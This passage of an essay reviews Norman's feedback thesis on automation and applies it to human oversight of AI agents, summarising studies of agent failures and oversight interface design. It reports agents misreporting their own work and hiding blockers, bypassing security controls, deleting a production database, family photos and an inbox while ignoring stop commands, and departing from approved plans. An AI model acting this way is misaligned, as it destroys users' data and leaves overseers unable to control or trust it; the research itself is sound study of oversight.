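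Norman's own explanation of why machines are silent supports them. Designers who leave out reports because a device can work without them may do the same with a cleverer device. A manufacturer can build a system that controls an aircraft but can't explain what is happening. Norman's remedy works only if "more intelligent" includes the ability to explain.

The argument also affects the claim that the amount of automation is not to blame. If designers give a machine more authority but keep displays that were only good enough for its old job, operators will get a smaller share of the information they need, even though the displays are no worse than before. This again raises the "culprit" question of whether to blame the displays or the added authority. Nobody can judge whether feedback is adequate without first asking how much the machine does.

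Woods and Sarter wanted displays to counter silent compensation by indicating when automation was having trouble, nearing the end of its authority, or competing with a pilot for the same control surface. They thought that a sound every time the automation adjusted the aircraft's trim would be too much and, like Norman, that simple threshold alarms were inadequate. Nine years after Norman's paper, they were still asking how to define an "extreme" correction in a way that accounts for the situation.

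Woods and Sarter also argued that people should be able to redirect part of a machine's work while it carries on with the rest. Otherwise, a user who sees the machine going wrong can only switch it off and do everything by hand, taking over a deteriorating situation without any help. Similarly, in a conference paper on recent literature, Bertheussen and Johnsen (2025) find that intervention gets harder as automation and complexity increase, and call for systems that users can observe, predict and direct. These proposals go beyond feedback, because directing a machine involves deciding which tasks it does and which the user does.

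### Norman on cars

Norman moved in the same direction in *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column on cars for specialists in human-computer interaction. He called over-automation a "well-known and well-studied problem", though he went on to blame accidents on poor communication between equipment and operators. He also summarized his earlier paper as demanding either no automation or full automation, a starker position than the paper took.

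In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a keynote talk to a symposium on automated vehicles, Norman explains the danger of partial automation differently. He recalls having argued that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because supervisors would become complacent. The 1989 paper does not discuss complacency, but the talk treats the machine's reliability as a cause of danger in its own right. After hundreds of hours without trouble, people come to expect none, and the better the automation becomes, the less they have to do and the more their minds wander. Norman cites decades of studies showing that people cannot watch idly for long and then quickly take control.

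The problem is worse in cars because drivers have so little time to react. Pilots of an airliner in trouble at cruising height may have several minutes, and they train regularly in simulators. A driver has one or two seconds, in which a car at 60 miles an hour travels up to 180 feet, and has probably had no training since passing a driving test. Norman therefore thought it unwise for California and other states to require a trained driver to sit ready to take over from an automated car. He returned to the subject with Steve Casner of NASA and Hutchins in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016), when fully autonomous cars still faced many obstacles.

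In the talk, Norman proposes "collaboration, not supervision". The driver would keep deciding where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, and the car would work out the precise steering and braking. He still wants feedback, above all a warning when the automation is nearing its limits, and gives examples that do not demand constant attention, such as a vibrating steering wheel or parking beeps that quicken as an obstacle gets closer. But he now treats feedback as only part of the remedy, along with keeping the driver active.

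This is a larger revision than Norman's own summaries suggest. The 1989 argument implies that a captain whose autopilot reported its rising effort would have been about as safe as one with a talkative first officer. Under the 2014 argument, that captain would still be at risk after a few hundred uneventful hours, because he would have stopped listening. If so, a machine can leave a person with too little to do, which is much of what critics meant by over-automation. The advice also resembles the 2014 meta-analysis's recommendation to keep people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over.

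Norman only partly agreed with the critics. He called full automation the cure for road deaths and expected even partial automation to reduce the number of accidents, though he feared the remaining ones would be bigger. He objected to automation that is nearly full, where a person is still responsible but has almost nothing to do. As evidence that collaboration works, he pointed to a team that had built a rescue robot for a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. He cited no experiment showing that drivers who give their car high-level guidance take over better than drivers who only watch it.

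## The thesis applied to the oversight of AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task for a person, such as fixing a program, tidying a folder or ordering groceries. Its user is in much the same position as the captain in Norman's thought experiments, but usually has no training for the role and only a loose idea of how the agent will do the job. Human oversight means monitoring an automated system while being able to correct, stop or overrule it. The old disagreement about automation has carried over into research on human oversight.

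*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites Norman's 1990 paper once, to support the strong claim that the severity of an agent's failure depends on how little of its behaviour the user can see, not on how much the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts instead from Bainbridge's ironies of automation. It argues that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, which better feedback alone would not fix.

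### What users of AI agents report

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to help find accounts of agents that had handled a task in ways their users did not expect, leaving out service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent. They found 4,367 such posts, describing 6,623 failures, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds.

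The most common kind of failure, at 15%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In another 10%, agents gave false reports of their own actions. One agent reported that it had finished a job on 15 files, but the user later found that one of them had not changed.

Better feedback would help more with the first problem than with the second. A user who can see that an agent is making no progress can stop it. But a progress report is useless if the agent misreports its progress, and may be worse than nothing because it gives the user a reason not to check. Norman's autopilots were silent, but they did not issue false reports. Mittal and colleagues recommend evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account, such as screenshots or a short replay of what it did.

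They also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. The kinds rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Participants rated bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking, and misreporting the agent's own work as both serious and hard to notice.

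Mittal and colleagues connect this result to Norman, but it does not support his claim about the amount of automation, because they did not measure how much the agents did. Some of their ratings even count against it. Participants gave low severity scores to agents that asked for permission too often (1.9 out of 5) and agents that stopped too early (2.4), both of which do too little. They gave the highest score, 4.2, to agents that bypassed security controls, which the user never allowed. People seem to care about what an agent does as well as whether they can see it.

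The ratings also record what people expected to notice rather than what they did notice. Only 187 of the 365 ratings came from participants who had experienced the failure they were rating. These participants rated failures as less severe and easier to notice than did those who only found them plausible. Some of the correlation may reflect how people imagine unfamiliar risks.

The Reddit posts cannot show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post about and most of these communities are about coding or running models. Some kinds of failure came up more often in the posts than others, but this had no relation to how many survey participants had experienced them. The participants' memories were also unreliable. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure without prompting, and none of them mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 who read a scenario about it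 said they had experienced it. Neither method can count failures that nobody noticed, which matter most to Norman's thesis.

### How much an agent does between checks

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 ways in which interaction between people and agents breaks down. They also divided the incidents by autonomy, with a person involved in each thing the system did in 453 and the system taking the lead in the other 242. They concluded that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent completes between the points where the user is involved. Whoever deploys the agent sets that amount, so the same model can fail differently on the same task.

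Wang and colleagues are closer to the critics of over-automation than to Norman, although they want controls between full delegation and full manual work. Some of their cases fit Norman's diagnosis well. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to clean up a desktop but could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

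In other cases feedback would have come too late. A coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and even perfect continuous feedback would only have told the user about the loss as it happened. To be useful, the feedback would have to come before the deletion, and the agent would have to wait for an answer. But waiting gives a decision back to the user, so at this speed better feedback works only if it comes with less automation. When another agent began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox, the user noticed but lacked control, because the agent carried on through repeated commands to stop.

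Wang and colleagues base their conclusion about autonomy on a close reading of cases, not a measured comparison. The databases contain publicly reported failures, and the researchers draw no inference from differences in the counts. All 12 kinds of breakdown occurred at both levels of autonomy, so high autonomy is not necessary for any of them. Failures at the two levels differed in form, such as whether they reached people who had never used the agent.

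### Overseers who wear out

Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a person can oversee an agent for long. People who hand over a task gradually lose the skill to judge whether it was done well. Agents also produce more than anyone can review, including plans, reasoning, commands to other software and messages between their components. And users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue.

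Norman's remedy assumes an overseer who can make use of good information. If working with agents erodes the overseer's judgement, they will be less able to use even a better report. In response to the objection that better tools and transparency will solve the problem, Mitchell and colleagues agree that both are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor people to the machine's view and can increase misplaced trust. They add that no interface can fully deal with the fatigue of a long session.

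Their evidence on skill loss is the weakest part of the case. Much of it comes from older automation, chatbots and other AI tools, and from developers' own accounts of their work. One study they cite found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that people who supervise agents become worse at catching errors.

A more obvious problem is that an AI system can produce more output than a person can check. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. An agent working on a large program can produce far more to check.

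Norman could reply that a flood of detail is not good feedback. Mittal and colleagues similarly write that raw logs record what an agent did but leave the user to work out how it relates to the task, and they suggest organizing the record around the user's goals. That would help with volume but would not restore a lost skill. A clear summary of changes to a program is of limited use to someone who can no longer tell whether the changes are right.

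Approval fatigue resembles the problem Norman complained about with alarms, because in both cases people learn to dismiss interruptions that usually turn out to be harmless. The designer also faces the same trade-off. If an agent asks for approval too often, the user learns to click "yes" by habit, but if it asks too rarely, it takes consequential steps alone. The ratings in Mittal and colleagues' survey suggest that users mind being asked too rarely much more than being asked too often.

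An approval request has an advantage over an alarm because the agent waits for the answer. But a user who approves a request without reading it has authorized the action, unlike a pilot who ignores an alarm, and may be blamed for it. Norman's alternative to alarms, continual and unobtrusive information, would not be enough when an agent is about to delete a database, because the safeguard there is to interrupt the user and wait for approval.

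Mitchell and colleagues propose changes both to the software and to the way organizations use it:

- Users could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and the agent could require explicit verification before a consequential step.
- Agents could have clear limits within which they need no approval, and could present related actions together for review.
- Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, though the researchers warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.
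- Overseers could take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.

Only some of these measures are feedback in Norman's sense. Practising without AI deliberately reduces automation for part of the working week, and of these measures it most directly addresses Bainbridge's point about skills. The paper argues for a list of proposals but does not test whether they work in combination.

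European law also requires more than feedback. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what the system does. Watching for anomalies and interpreting outputs depend on feedback. Alertness depends on the overseer's state and working conditions, and the remaining requirements are about control. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

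### Changing what overseers see

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. After six weeks they described the work as repetitive, and their biggest concern was that they could not tell whether their comments made any difference.

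In week nine the researchers gave the tutors a new interface. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own reviews. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments, so that the tutors could see some effect of their work.

Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood the task and their own performance, and the eighth tutor's rating did not change. They liked choosing which conversations to read and sharing them with colleagues. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues concluded that interface design could not fix this. The tutors needed their corrections to affect the assistant's behaviour.

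In control-loop terms, the tutors could supply corrections but could hardly ever see the error shrink. They lacked feedback, and a better display of the conversations would not have provided it. They also had no agreed idea of how the assistant ought to behave, and they noticed that their comments contradicted one another. A control loop needs a desired state. Somebody has to choose it, and more information about the assistant would not have removed the need for that choice.

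The study measured how the work felt to the tutors, but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. It had no comparison group, the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and several things changed at once. It mainly helps show why overseers might lose interest even when they can read everything the machine writes.

A second study, *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), did measure performance. It presents a system for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The system displays the agent's plan and any changes to it, and lets a person edit the plan or mark the screen to show what should happen. The researchers first ran 38 difficult tasks without human help, and 26 did not succeed. They reran those 26 with the visible plan and a person stepping in about twice per task, and 17 succeeded completely and 6 partly.

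That is a large improvement, but the second run added both better information and human help, so the comparison does not show how much the visible plan contributed. Some tasks might also have gone better simply because it was a second attempt. The comparison also does not show whether ordinary users would spot the errors. In an earlier session with a prototype, most of the six participants struggled to judge whether the agent was making meaningful progress.

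Another weakness of a visible plan is that the agent may not follow it. In Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data, 12% of the failures were departures from the expected course of work, often from a plan that the user had approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Someone who assumes this may check the work less carefully because the plan looked good.

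Neither study isolates the effect of feedback on how well people catch errors. Researchers could measure it using the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They could put the same errors into an agent's work, give each group of people a different kind of report, and count how many errors each group found. To test Norman's full thesis, they would also have to vary how much of the task the agent did.

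### Capable machines that leave things out

In 1989, Norman could only imagine a machine that keeps people informed as a good colleague does. Current models can explain their work in ordinary language, so people can now see whether the models keep them informed in this way.

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

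These omissions seem similar to silent compensation, though that is an interpretation of OpenAI's finding, not part of it. In both cases the machine meets a difficulty and the person sees no sign of it. But the autopilots in Norman's cases corrected a growing fault until they could no longer compensate, whereas a model that cannot find a file may leave part of the job undone. The autopilots also weren't built to describe their difficulties, while the new models could have mentioned the missing file in a sentence.

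The finding counts against the idea that more intelligent machines will automatically give good feedback. It fits Woods and Sarter's warning that making capable machines observable is a separate design task. However, the success of the extra instructions supports Norman's practical advice, because OpenAI improved the models' reporting without giving them less to do. A defender of Norman could add that these models are still at the intermediate stage of intelligence he warned about. But without an independent way to tell when a machine has passed that stage, no example of a capable but uninformative machine could count against him.

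In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) offers a possible reason for such omissions. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, more dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report all significant findings, but often left it out when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

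| Model | Mentioned the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

In another condition, Shin told the models to report the nodule and nothing else, and none of them mentioned the danger. It is fair to say that they were only following instructions there. But a request for a detailed work-up does not forbid a warning, and a good colleague would give one. The pattern resembles Norman's explanation of silent machines, except that the function is defined by the person writing the request instead of a designer, and the model does only what the request covers.

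The experiment is also relevant to Norman's doubt that a machine of his day could recognize unforeseen problems. When asked an open question, these models recognized the dangerous findings without a list, so the remaining difficulty was getting them to report what they could already identify.

In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, Shin added a separate AI reviewer with an open-ended brief, and it recovered every finding that the first model had left out. The reviewer provides feedback without requiring the first model to do less. However, the scenarios were artificial and the four models are older. Susceptibility to narrow requests also varied greatly across the seven models in the wider study, and one leading model reliably reported the danger despite the narrow request.
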